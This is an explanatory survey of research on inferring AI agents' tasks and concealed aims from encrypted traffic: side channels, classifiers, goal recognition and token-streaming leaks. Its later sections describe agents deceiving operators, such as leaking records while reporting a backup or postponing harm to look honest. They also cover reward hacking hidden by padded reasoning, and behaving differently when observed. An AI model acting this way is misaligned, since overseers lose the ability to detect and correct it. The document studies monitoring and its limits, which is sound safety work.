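# What timing and traffic patterns reveal about an AI agent's hidden plans

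## What an outside observer can see when an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software sends the model a request, and the model replies with an action to take. The software carries out the action with a tool, for example by running a search, loading a web page, or executing a shell command, and includes the result in the next request. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer instead of an action. A request to the model and its reply make up a model call, and each use of a tool is a tool call. Most of these calls cross a network, and nearly all of that traffic is encrypted.

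Encryption hides a message's content but not its size, timing or direction, and often not its destination. These visible details are called metadata. Traffic analysis means inferring what communicating parties are doing from metadata alone. It depends on side channels, which leak information through a system's behaviour rather than through the content of its messages.

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much traffic analysis can reveal about the work of AI agents. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats the traffic between a user and an agent as a threat to the user's privacy, because an eavesdropper could analyze it. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for network administrators who want to use the same kind of evidence to audit agents without reading private content.

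### One run, step by step

Suppose a woman asks an agent on her laptop whether she can take ibuprofen while taking lithium. The agent's software runs on the laptop, and the language model it uses runs on a company's servers.

Traffic begins with the first model call, when the software sends the company's servers the question, standing instructions and a list of available tools. Networks carry this message in packets, small units of data each labeled with the sender's and destination's addresses. Somebody watching the laptop's connection can see the company's address, when the message was sent, how many bytes went out and, after a pause, how many came back, but they cannot read the question. In this run, few bytes come back because the reply is a brief instruction to search the web.

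How a web search appears to an outside observer depends on how the agent runs it. Li and colleagues recorded network traffic alongside the logs of Claude Code, an agent program from Anthropic, running with a DeepSeek model. In that setup, Claude Code passes searches to the model's servers, so an observer sees only more traffic to the model and no connection to a search engine. Other agents send their queries to a separate search service, so an observer sees a new destination but can't read the query.

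Fetching a page reveals more to the observer. The laptop first looks up the site's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. It then opens an encrypted connection, but the opening handshake usually carries the site's name unencrypted. The observer now knows that the laptop contacted a drug-information site, when it did so, and roughly how much it downloaded. According to *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025), such an observer still can't see the page's full address (including any search terms in it), the page's content, the user's prompt or the agent's intermediate queries. In this example, the observer never sees the word "lithium".

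Even the site's name is visible only under certain conditions. Jeong and colleagues assume that the user has not turned on encrypted DNS or handshake encryption and is not using a virtual private network or Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is visiting which site. Many sites also use shared delivery servers that can mask their names, so the researchers ran further tests in which the observer saw only 80% or 60% of the domains.

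For the last step, the software sends the model everything gathered so far, including the text of the page, so this request is much larger than the first. The model replies with the answer, which arrives differently from a file. A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and many services send each piece as soon as it exists, which is called token streaming. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up in which the server sends each chunk of text as a separate message over a connection that stays open. The size of each encrypted message then varies with the length of its chunk, and the gaps between messages vary with how fast the model generates text, though network delays blur this timing somewhat.

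An observer who records the whole run ends up with a list of packets. Pouryousef and colleagues write such a record, called a trace, as

F = {(t₁, s₁, d₁), …, (tₙ, sₙ, dₙ)}

where t is a packet's time relative to the start, s its size and d its direction. Most of what traffic analysts compute comes from these three columns. The gap between one packet and the next is the inter-arrival time. An unbroken run of packets in the same direction is a burst, and its duration is the time from its first packet to its last. The trace of the question about lithium would contain an outbound burst for each model call, a pause while the model worked, and an inbound run of packets for the reply. Somewhere in the middle would be the DNS lookup and the exchange with the drug site.

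### Where the observer stands

An observer's vantage point, the place on the path from which it sees the traffic, determines what it can see. If the agent in the example ran on its maker's servers and the woman reached it through her browser, her internet provider would no longer see a connection to the drug site, because the maker's servers would fetch the page.

| Vantage point | Possible observer | What is visible | What is not |
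|---|---|---|---|
| Link between user and hosted agent | Internet provider, operator of a Wi-Fi network | Sizes, times and directions of everything that passes between user and agent | The agent's own model calls and page visits, which start from its maker's servers |
| Link between a local agent and its model | Internet provider, network operator | Each model call, with its pauses and its streamed reply | Prompts, replies, and tools that run on the user's own machine |
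| The agent's connections to websites | Internet provider, VPN company | Usually the names of sites, their order, and the timing and volume of visits | Full page addresses, page content, the user's question |
| The website | Its operator | Every request and action on its own pages, unencrypted | The user's instructions and the agent's traffic with other sites |
| Firewall of the agent's network | Employer's security team | Model calls, DNS lookups and downloads together | Encrypted content, and anything that never leaves the machine |

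Tool calls leave only indirect traces in the traffic between a user and a hosted agent, but these can be quite distinct. Zhang and colleagues recorded six typical cases. A web search produced bursts of traffic during retrieval and again during the summary. When an agent drew a diagram through a slow outside service, a text description came first, then a long silence, then several more requests from the user's browser. A search of the scientific literature began with a quick call and continued with a sustained flow of text. Running code on a remote machine produced a long exchange with many steps. Image generation produced a description, a wait and then one large burst. Conversation without tools produced a fairly even flow.

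People often run agents locally to keep sensitive questions away from outside companies, but a local agent visits websites from the user's own connection, where an observer can see the traffic. Jeong and colleagues studied research agents, which read many sites before writing a report, and counted 70 to 140 distinct domains per query. Running the model on the laptop as well removes the model calls from this traffic but leaves the website visits.

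Unlike the other observers in the table, a website's operator can read the whole visit, because the site is one end of the encrypted connection. But the operator lacks the context. *AgentTell* (2026) formalizes this problem. A user gives an agent a two-step task. The agent does one step at one site, then moves to a second site, whose operator is watching. The second page offers one action for each possible value of a private fact the agent may have learned earlier, plus some general actions that would finish the task without depending on that fact. If the agent's choice varies with the private fact, the choice itself is a side channel that does not rely on packet sizes.

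An observer at a firewall can see the most encrypted traffic, but seeing more does not always improve guesses about what an agent is doing. Li and colleagues trained eight classifiers to recognise which of five kinds of work an agent was doing. Compared with using the full traffic, average accuracy was 5.56 percentage points higher with only the model calls and 4.31 points lower with everything except the model calls. The other traffic still carried information, since accuracy without model calls ranged from 0.392 to 0.627, but these classifiers used it poorly when it was combined with the model calls.

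### How a classifier turns traffic into a guess

Traces don't come labeled with what the agent was doing, so researchers run agents many times themselves, recording the packets and noting each agent's activity. They train a classifier on some of these traces to detect the statistical patterns associated with each label, then test it on traces that weren't used in training. A pattern distinctive enough to identify what produced it is called a fingerprint. An eavesdropper would have to use much the same method. As Jeong and colleagues point out, real users' prompts are private, so the observer must train on substitutes and hope that real traffic resembles them.

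How researchers split the collection into training and test sets affects what a score means. If the same prompt is in both sets, a classifier can score well by recognising it. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers of prompt types on 48 prompts and tested them on 12 others. Li and colleagues kept all the segments of each agent run in the same set, and they masked the network addresses, which a classifier could otherwise have used as a shortcut.

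The usual measures are easiest to follow with real numbers. Li and colleagues tested classifiers on 209 agent runs, of which 20 were malicious. One of the classifiers, Deep Fingerprinting, comes from research on recognising websites. Its published rates work out as follows:

- It caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs. Recall, the share of the cases sought that a classifier finds, was 0.85.
- It flagged 2 of the 189 innocent runs, a false-positive rate of 0.011.
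- Of its 19 alarms, 17 were correct. That share is precision, here 0.89.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and came to 0.87. It is low whenever either of the two is low.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 0.976. This makes the classifier look better than it is, because a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.904 on the same runs. Precision is also an imperfect measure, because it falls as the cases sought become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. When a classifier chooses among many labels, researchers often average recall or F1 over the labels and compare the result with chance, which is 10% for ten equally common labels.

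Scores also depend on whether the test includes unfamiliar cases. In a closed-world test, every trace belongs to a class in the classifier's training data, so the classifier only has to pick the best match. In an open-world test, it must also be able to reject traces from unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues ran both tests with 50 agents. The median F1 for identifying an agent was above 0.85 in the closed world and stayed above 0.80 when they added unfamiliar agents. That is a modest loss, but it covers only the unfamiliar agents that the researchers chose to include. Pouryousef and colleagues test only in the closed world. They also assume that the observer can correctly split the traffic into separate interactions, which is difficult on a busy connection.

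### Where the methods come from

In a brochure quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *The History of Traffic Analysis* (2014), Donald Borrmann and four co-authors define traffic analysis as the study of the "external" features of communications, and leave the content of coded messages to cryptanalysis. During the First World War, French analysts who could not read German radio messages diagrammed the German army's structure by tracking which stations talked to each other and how often. Unencrypted German messages later confirmed the diagrams.

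Traffic analysis can sometimes reveal military plans. According to *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, an article in *Cryptologic Quarterly*, the number of messages in one German cipher rose noticeably several days before an operation, which let analysts forecast roughly when some of the offensives of spring and summer 1918 would begin. They could do this without deciphering the day's messages, but they had to know that army corps used this cipher mainly for orders connected with an advance. Otherwise, the rise would have shown only that activity had increased. In *Introduction to Traffic Analysis*, a declassified US National Security Agency text, Callimahos writes that the organisation of a radio network and the way messages move through it reflect "impending movements" and preparations for military activity. But a lack of traffic does not rule out an attack. The Japanese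 fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor sailed under radio silence, so analysts had no transmissions from it to count.

Timing first became a concern in computer security through cryptography. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that a computer takes slightly different amounts of time to process different inputs with a secret key. With enough measurements, an attacker could recover the entire key, which was more than such small variations had been expected to reveal. In Kocher's experiment, 250 timings were enough to distinguish a correct guess about part of the key from a wrong one in 88.5% of trials.

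A few years later, *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) extended timing attacks from computation to network traffic. SSH, an encrypted protocol for typing commands on a distant machine, sent each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user pressed the key, so the gaps between packets reproduced the rhythm of the typing. The researchers could use that rhythm to speed up an exhaustive search for passwords by a factor of 50. Token streaming has much the same structure, with a language model in place of the typist.

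Agent traffic analysis most closely resembles website fingerprinting, which tries to tell from encrypted traffic what site a person is visiting. Most of this work concerns Tor, which passes traffic through three relays so that none of them knows both the user and the destination. Someone watching the user's connection can still see the pattern of packets. Attacks achieved very high accuracy in laboratory tests, but researchers questioned these results early on. In 2014, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues argued in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* that the tests relied on assumptions about users, attackers and the web that may not hold in practice. Wang, in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, found that the best earlier attacks had poor precision when the pages sought were realistically rare. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) noted in *A Measurement of Genuine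 Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* that almost all earlier work had used synthetic data, so they assembled the first dataset of genuine Tor traces.

Results on real traffic have been mixed. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, were the first to evaluate the attack on genuine Tor traffic. Accuracy was above 95% when the attacker monitored 5 popular websites, but below 80% with as few as 25. They concluded that the attack was probably infeasible for more than a small set of sites. Song, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, collected traffic from 30 people on 20 modern, interactive websites and tested nine leading classifiers on it. All nine scored below 10% accuracy when trained only on scripted browsing. The weak point was the training data, since training on traffic from language-model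 agents that imitated people raised accuracy into the 80% range.

The newest Tor study is more favourable to the attacker. In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) tried to detect visits to chosen pages among real Tor traffic. With about one such visit for every ten others, their best classifier reached a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922. They attribute much of the difference from Cherubin and colleagues to training. The earlier attacker learned from traffic at the far end of Tor, where only a site's domain is visible, so all of a site's pages shared one label. Shadbeh and colleagues trained theirs on correctly labelled pages. They also put the observer at the user's entry relay, which can separate pages that load at the same time, something an internet provider struggles to do. But the visits the classifier had to find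 were still scripted, so the study shows that it can pick automated visits out of real traffic, not that it can pick out a person's.

Agents are automated, so the difference between scripted and human traffic may matter less for them, but other gaps between laboratory and practice remain. Li and colleagues collected part of their traffic in controlled local environments and acknowledge that its timing may differ from that of real deployments. Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompts to trigger each agent's core functions, because arbitrary questions often led to generic exchanges with few distinguishing features. In their example, an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question uses none of its special tools and produces no distinctive traffic.

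## Actions, tasks, plans and intentions: what there is to infer

A classifier that recognizes an email-writing agent from its traffic has identified a tool and perhaps a task. An observer may also want to know what the agent will do next and why. To distinguish these questions, suppose an employee asks an agent to back up a folder of customer records.

- An action is a single thing the agent does, such as listing the files in the folder or uploading one of them.
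- A task is what somebody has asked the agent to do, here to make a backup.
- A plan is the steps the agent is set to take, including those it has not yet taken. It might list the files, read them, compress them into an archive and upload the archive to the company's backup server.
- An intention is the goal for which the agent takes the steps. Presumably it is to leave the company with a safe copy, but an agent that meant to pass the records to an outsider could begin in exactly the same way.

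Actions that cross a network produce traffic as they happen. The later steps of a plan have not produced any yet, and an intention never crosses the network, so an observer has to infer it from the actions. Research on automated planning, which studies how to compute a sequence of steps that reaches a goal, also separates plans from goals. *Plan recognition design* distinguishes working out which goal an agent is pursuing from working out how the agent will achieve it.

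The word "plan" fits language-model agents only loosely. *SPORK* (2026), a study of how to speed up agents, points out that they choose their tool calls as they go, so no fixed chart of the steps exists in advance. Such an agent's plan is best understood as the steps it would take if every result came back as expected, and the next search result may change it.

"Intention" is more contentious. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) defines deception without mentioning intent, because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. The definition draws on the study of animal behaviour, where a bird that feigns injury counts as deceptive whatever it has in mind. Traffic analysis can work with an equally modest definition, in which an intention is the goal that the agent's steps serve.

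### Two meanings of "hidden"

A plan can be hidden because a user keeps it from outsiders or because an agent keeps it from the people it works for. The woman who asked about lithium has a private task, which encryption hides from her internet provider, but her agent conceals nothing from her. An agent that sends customer records to an outsider while reporting a successful backup has a concealed aim, and its own operator would most like to uncover it.

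The same inference can be a breach of privacy or a safeguard, depending on the case. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats both goal transparency and goal privacy as design problems. Goal transparency means arranging an environment so that agents show their goals early, and goal privacy means arranging it to prevent observers from recognising those goals.

It is also easier to train a classifier to recognise private tasks than concealed aims. Anyone can run an agent on a thousand ordinary questions and record the traffic, but nobody has a comparable collection of agents caught concealing an aim, so researchers usually have to stage the misbehaviour. Unlike an eavesdropper, an operator already knows the assigned task and only has to judge whether the agent is departing from it. Even so, success at guessing what users ask about is weak evidence that an overseer could spot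 an agent with a concealed aim.

### Inferring a goal from observed actions

A planning program starts from a goal and looks for steps that reach it. Plan recognition starts from some of the steps and looks for the goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave the problem a probabilistic form. The observer begins with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, then applies Bayes' rule:

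P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

Here G is a goal, O is the observed sequence of actions, and α is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The difficult term is P(O | G), the chance that an agent with that goal would act in that way. Ramírez and Geffner derive it from costs. They find the cheapest plan for the goal that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not, and subtract the second cost from the first to get a difference, Δ. Then

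P(O | G) ÷ P(not O | G) = e^(−βΔ)

where the positive number β sets how strongly agents favour cheap plans. If the observed actions are a detour on the way to a goal, Δ is positive and they count against that goal. If every route to the goal includes them, Δ is minus infinity and P(O | G) is 1.

For example, an agent that aims to back up the customer records must list the files, read them, compress them and upload the archive to the company's server. An agent that aims to leak the records must take the same first three steps, then upload the archive to an outside server. Each step takes one unit of effort, and before seeing any actions, the observer believes that one agent in a thousand aims to leak the records.

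After three steps, the observer has seen only what both goals require, so P(O | G) is 1 for each goal and the probability of a leak is still exactly 0.1%.

Then the agent uploads the archive to the outside server. An agent trying to leak the archive has to do this, but for an agent making a backup it is a wasted step. The lowest-cost backup plan has a cost of 5 with the upload and 4 without it, so Δ is 1. With β at 1, the chance that a backup agent would upload the archive is 1 ÷ (1 + e), or about 0.27, and the probability of a leak rises only to about 0.4%. With β at 10, that chance is about 0.00005 and the probability of a leak is 96%. The result therefore depends on how strictly the observer assumes that agents avoid needless steps. A low β is the realistic choice for a language model that often takes such steps.

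Ramírez and Geffner's method needed few observations in simulation. In an intrusion-detection problem with 15 possible goals, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely, even when the program received only a tenth of the actions, and on average fewer than two goals shared the top rank. But the program had information that someone watching encrypted traffic can't count on having: a list of goals that included the true one, the starting situation, and the correct identity of every action it received.

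### How long a goal can stay hidden

In the example, no observer could have told the goals apart before the fourth step. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, turned this kind of delay into a measure. They call a path non-distinctive if it is the opening stretch of an optimal plan for one goal and also of an optimal plan for another. The worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, of a setting D is the length of its longest non-distinctive path:

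wcd(D) = max |π|, taken over all non-distinctive paths π in D

Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is the largest number of steps an agent can take while more than one goal on the list still fits them. For the customer records the wcd is 3, so once an observer has seen four steps, at most one goal fits.

Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is a property of the setting, not the agent, so a designer can lower it. Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport where domestic passengers turn one way and international passengers the other. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the wcd is 4. Adding one barrier makes passengers choose at the entrance, which cuts the wcd to 0 without lengthening anyone's shortest route. A company could do something similar by requiring agents to open the connection to an upload's destination before they read any files.

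The original measure assumes that agents act optimally, that the outcomes of actions are certain and that the observer sees everything. None of this holds for language-model agents under encryption. Later work relaxed the assumptions one at a time. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, dropped the assumption of optimality, and Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, dealt with uncertain outcomes. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* comes closest to traffic analysis, because it counts the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals the goal. That number can be much larger than when every action is visible. If an observer can see the size of the archive's upload but not its destination, the backup and the leak look alike from beginning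 to end, so the observer can't tell which one the agent is carrying out.

### Why metadata cannot reveal more than behaviour

A better classifier would not help that observer, and information theory explains why. Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | Y) is what remains of it once Y is known, then

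I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Two equally likely goals create one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between the goal and the agent's actions is 0 bits after the three shared steps and 1 bit after the upload.

An agent's plan affects its traffic only by way of what the agent does. Ramírez and Geffner build a similar condition into their model, where the observed actions depend on the goal only through the plan. For any chain of this kind, from plan to behaviour to metadata, the data-processing inequality holds:

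I(plan; metadata) ≤ I(plan; behaviour)

Metadata cannot reveal more about the plan than behaviour does, because someone who already knows the behaviour learns nothing further about the plan from the metadata. Behaviour and metadata together therefore give exactly as much information about the plan as behaviour alone, and metadata alone cannot give more than the two together. Encryption and noise usually widen the gap between what behaviour reveals and what metadata reveals. If the observer could read the upload's destination in only four runs out of five, at random, the metadata would give 0.8 bits of information about the plan instead of a full bit.

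The inequality limits only what traffic can add to what an observer already knows. The analysts who forecast German offensives in 1918 from message counts had first learned what the cipher was for. Behaviour also has to cover everything the agent does, including how long it takes. If an agent reasons for longer when preparing a leak, its behaviour has already changed by the time it lists the first file, so a pause could reveal a step the agent has not yet taken.

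### From traffic to intention in five premises

Anyone who proposes to detect an agent's harmful intention from its traffic, early enough to act, relies on five premises.

1. Agents with different plans behave differently before the harm occurs. Harmful and harmless runs that match step for step until the damage is done would refute this, and malicious coding that resembles ordinary coding is an obvious candidate.
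2. The difference survives encryption. This fails if everything that sets the harmful run apart lies in the content of its messages, while sizes, times, directions and destinations stay the same.
3. The observer has labelled examples of both kinds of run. A classifier that did well on staged misbehaviour and badly on the genuine article would show that it had learned from the wrong examples.
4. The agent's behaviour does not shift after the classifier's training. A new model version or a new tool could change the pattern, and so could an agent that acts differently when it is likely to be under observation. The sign would be a drop in accuracy on later traffic.
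5. False alarms stay manageable. On a service with a million innocent runs a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms daily. The premise fails if reviewers cannot work through them, or stop taking them seriously.

An overseer looking for concealed aims needs all five. An eavesdropper who wants to learn private tasks needs fewer, because there is no harm to prevent, examples are easy to make, and a wrong guess about someone's question has little consequence for the eavesdropper. Even with all five, the overseer's classifier can show only that a run resembles earlier runs that ended in a leak. To infer an intention, the overseer must also argue that no innocent goal would explain the same behaviour about as well.

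### Identical steps and postponed harm

Suppose two agents back up customer records to the same company server, taking the same steps at the same pace. One is doing its job, while the other is putting the records where an accomplice with access to the server can fetch them. Because the agents behave identically, the data-processing inequality implies that their traffic can't reveal which is which. Only outside knowledge, such as who has access to the server, could help tell them apart.

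Even a complete transcript may leave an agent's aim in doubt. Taylor and Bergen had 18 language models play simple two-player games in which the model could send the other player a message about its own move. The models were not instructed to deceive. In one cooperative game, both players did best if both chose A, while B was the safe choice. Models announced A and played B in 244 trials, and announced B and played A in 66. They may have been protecting themselves against an unreliable partner or mishandling the payoff numbers. The researchers could see every message and move, but they decline to draw any conclusion about whether the models had intentions.

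An agent can also postpone its harmful step until next month, or until a particular event, and behave like an honest one in the meantime. The delay lengthens the opening that the harmful and honest plans share, and the observer's estimate of the probability of harm stays at its prior until the delay ends. An overseer may still catch the harmful step as it happens, which can be valuable, but will not have predicted it.

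There may also be no settled plan to infer. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up, such as losing a raise by correcting a manager's mistaken praise. When a model reasoned afresh about a dilemma it had first resolved deceptively, a large share of its new answers were honest. The researchers also asked a second model to predict decisions from the written reasoning, cut off just before it revealed the answer. The second model correctly predicted about 97% of the honest decisions but only about 53% of the deceptive ones, no better than chance. A more perceptive reader might do better, but an observer of packets sees far less than the text, so predicting the choice from timing alone looks unpromising.

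### What a long pause can mean

A long silence before an agent's next step may mean that it is reasoning, or equally that it is waiting for a slow tool or a busy server.

Slow tools account for some very long silences. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The calls lasted from milliseconds to hours. Only 4% took longer than a minute, but they made up 85% of total tool time. The type of tool did not reliably predict the delay, since the same tool can run a trivial command or a lengthy test. Web tools also have a few very slow calls. *SPORK* reports a median wait of 1.19 seconds on one set of difficult browsing tasks, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

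Busy servers can produce delays just as long. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same questions to commercial model services every hour for five days, with the length of the answers fixed. Llama-3.1-405B took between 6.5 and 450 seconds to respond, a 69-fold difference that had nothing to do with the question. The researchers suggest the cause was queues for scarce processors or disturbances in the cloud systems that host the model. The standard deviation of response times was 135% of the mean for Llama-3.1-70B but under 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

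An observer on the link between a local agent and its model can narrow down the cause of a pause. A pause between the model's reply and the next request suggests that a tool is running or that the user has not yet typed anything. A pause between a request and its reply suggests that the delay is on the model's servers. The model may be reasoning, the request may be queued, or, on some services, a web search may be running, and the observer cannot tell reasoning from queuing. If the whole agent runs on its maker's servers, an observer on the user's side cannot tell even these two kinds of pause apart.

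There is no general rule for how agents divide their time between the model and tools. In the tests reported by *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounted for 71% to 98% of the running time. In other applications, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that a simulated desktop took up more than 70% of one agent's time and running experiments took up 90% of another's. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the share of time spent on tools, excluding start-up time, ranged from 0% to 86% across tasks. An observer who doesn't already know what kind of work the agent is doing therefore has little basis for attributing a pause to reasoning.

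### Whether deception takes longer

Even if an observer could isolate the time an agent spends reasoning, it would be evidence of a concealed aim only if deceptive reasoning differed in length from honest reasoning. In people, the difference is small. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies in which liars were slower to respond by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

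The most direct test on language models found a much larger difference. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. The models used 10%, 51% and 68% fewer reasoning tokens when playing the truth-teller than when playing the liar. One model skipped reasoning altogether in 28% of its truthful runs and 6% of its lying ones.

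Lying itself may not have caused the extra reasoning. Morales and colleagues had expected indifference to take the least reasoning, since an indifferent speaker does not need to work out the truth, but it took about as much as lying in two models and more in the third. Some of the extra text was about what the role required or whether the instruction was a test, and an agent that deceives out of learned habit might not produce such text. The results are also averages over the same questions asked in each role, and the researchers did not test whether the length of a single answer could expose a lie.

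Taylor and Bergen's games come closer to spontaneous deception. The four reasoning models in their study wrote significantly more before trials in which their message misrepresented their move, though nobody had told them to mislead. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and it shows only a correlation. They suggest that training for honesty may conflict with training for strategic reasoning, and that this conflict may lengthen the reasoning.

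Yuan and colleagues found that their models became more honest the longer they reasoned, which seems to contradict both studies. But they mostly set the length of the reasoning, from 1 to 64 sentences, and measured honesty, whereas Morales and colleagues set the honesty and measured the length. The results can both be true if extra reasoning makes honesty more likely, but a model that deceives anyway needs more words to do it. To an observer, a long pause could therefore suggest either honesty or deception.

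Other kinds of dishonesty do not show up as longer output. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with a loophole that let them earn full marks without solving them. The models that exploited it needed only a small part of their written reasoning to reach the rewarded answer, but they padded the shortcut with a plausible derivation, so the length of the reasoning did not give them away. The researchers exposed the cheating by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an early answer, which an outside observer cannot do. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 models on whether their reasoning admitted that a planted hint had changed their answer, and found no consistent relation between a model's typical reasoning length and its candour. A given model might still write more when it is being less candid, as earlier research had found. Visible answers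 may even get shorter. In *RogueAI* (2026), a dialogue game, the deceptive agent's replies averaged 70.7 words and the truthful agent's 75.1.

None of these studies settles whether longer hidden reasoning accompanies deception by an agent at work. A decisive study would need agents that deceive without instruction while using tools, honest runs of the same tasks for comparison, and a test on single cases. It would also have to measure response time on a real network, because time is only an approximate measure of reasoning length. In the data of Morales and colleagues, the correlation between response time and the number of reasoning tokens was at least 0.97 for the two models on the researchers' own machines, but 0.78 for the one on a hosted service. The model with the largest effect used about three times as many reasoning tokens for a lie as for the truth. A threefold difference in response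 time would be noticeable on a service as steady as Gemini 1.5 Pro's was in 2025, but the delays that Bian and colleagues recorded for Llama-3.1-405B would hide it.

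## What the streaming of a model's reply reveals

A response time is one number per model call. When a service streams its reply, an observer also gets the size and arrival time of each piece, and a long reply can have hundreds of pieces. Since 2024, researchers have tested how much of a conversation they can infer from these sizes and times. They worked mostly with chatbot-style questions and answers, but an agent's model calls can be streamed the same way.

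### Packet sizes and word lengths

Modern web encryption hides what a message contains but adds only a small fixed amount to its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a constant. If each token travels in its own packet, the packet's size gives away the number of characters in the token. Leaving spaces aside, "Take it with food" would appear as 4, 2, 4, 4. So would "Walk to your door", and the lengths alone can't decide between them. For a sentence with just two missing nouns, one of four letters and one of five, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, counted nearly 800,000 grammatical ways to fill the gaps.

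To choose among the possible texts, the researchers trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into text. They scored each reconstruction by how close its meaning was to the original's, with 1 as a perfect match, and counted any score above 0.5 as revealing the topic. They tested it on 10,000 replies from GPT-4. For the first segment of each reply, roughly a sentence, 55% of the reconstructions scored above 0.5 and 29% above 0.9. The paper's abstract presents these as figures for responses in general, but the average reply had more than 12 sentences. For whole replies, the figures were 38% and 5%. Only about 0.3% of the reconstructions matched the original character for character.

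A reconstruction can also pass despite an important mistake. One that passed was about foods that help with "weight loss and inflammation", but the original said "mental focus and productivity". An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about food, but not why.

Openings were easier to reconstruct because chatbots begin many replies with the same stock phrases. Weiss and colleagues had trained their model on earlier GPT-4 replies, which taught it those phrases. When they trained it on ordinary web text instead, the success rate on openings fell to 5%, so most of the method's success depended on knowing how the chatbot writes.

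Real traffic was harder to read than the clean test data. In traffic captured from OpenAI and Microsoft services, 18% to 53% of openings passed. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to a model, because the API put two tokens in each packet.

These results describe services as they were in early 2024. Cloudflare, which hosts models for other companies, soon began adding random filler to each piece of a reply. OpenAI's API later stopped sending tokens in fixed pairs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NETECHO* that it now groups them less predictably, which defeats the 2024 method in its original form. However, later experiments showed that packet sizes still carry information.

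### Why some text arrives faster

A language model normally needs one pass through its network for every token it writes, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. Speculative decoding uses this to save time. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and generation resumes from there. When the text is predictable, such as a count from 1 to 100, the large model accepts many tokens at a time. It rejects more of the draft when the text is harder to predict, so the reply arrives more slowly.

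*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) shows when this kind of optimisation appeared in GPT-4. The June 2023 version took as long over easy requests as over hard ones. A preview version of its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, was 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast. OpenAI had not disclosed which techniques it used, but the researchers only needed the speed to depend on the text.

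The researchers then tested whether timing revealed the subject of a conversation. On open-source models with five different speed-up methods, a classifier told medical conversations from programming ones in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases after several exchanges, compared with 50% by chance. They reached 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o from a single reply on the ChatGPT website, using packet sizes as well as times. They also correctly identified a reply's language, out of ten possibilities, in just under half of cases, compared with 10% by chance.

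The test covered only two subjects, and Carlini and Nasr acknowledge that it is not fully open-world because real users can ask about anything. They also found that a timing fingerprint can stop working. They trained classifiers on one day's traffic and tested them for a month. Accuracy held steady on the Claude models, declined gradually on GPT-4, and dropped suddenly to chance on GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. An observer would not have detected such a change without continuing to collect labelled traffic.

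Someone who can insert text into the prompt is in a much stronger position than an eavesdropper, who controls no part of the conversation. On an open-source system, Carlini and Nasr wrote questions that the large model could answer and the small one could not, then timed the replies. With the best question, they could tell from the timing 97% of the time whether they had correctly guessed the first digit of a secret number in the prompt.

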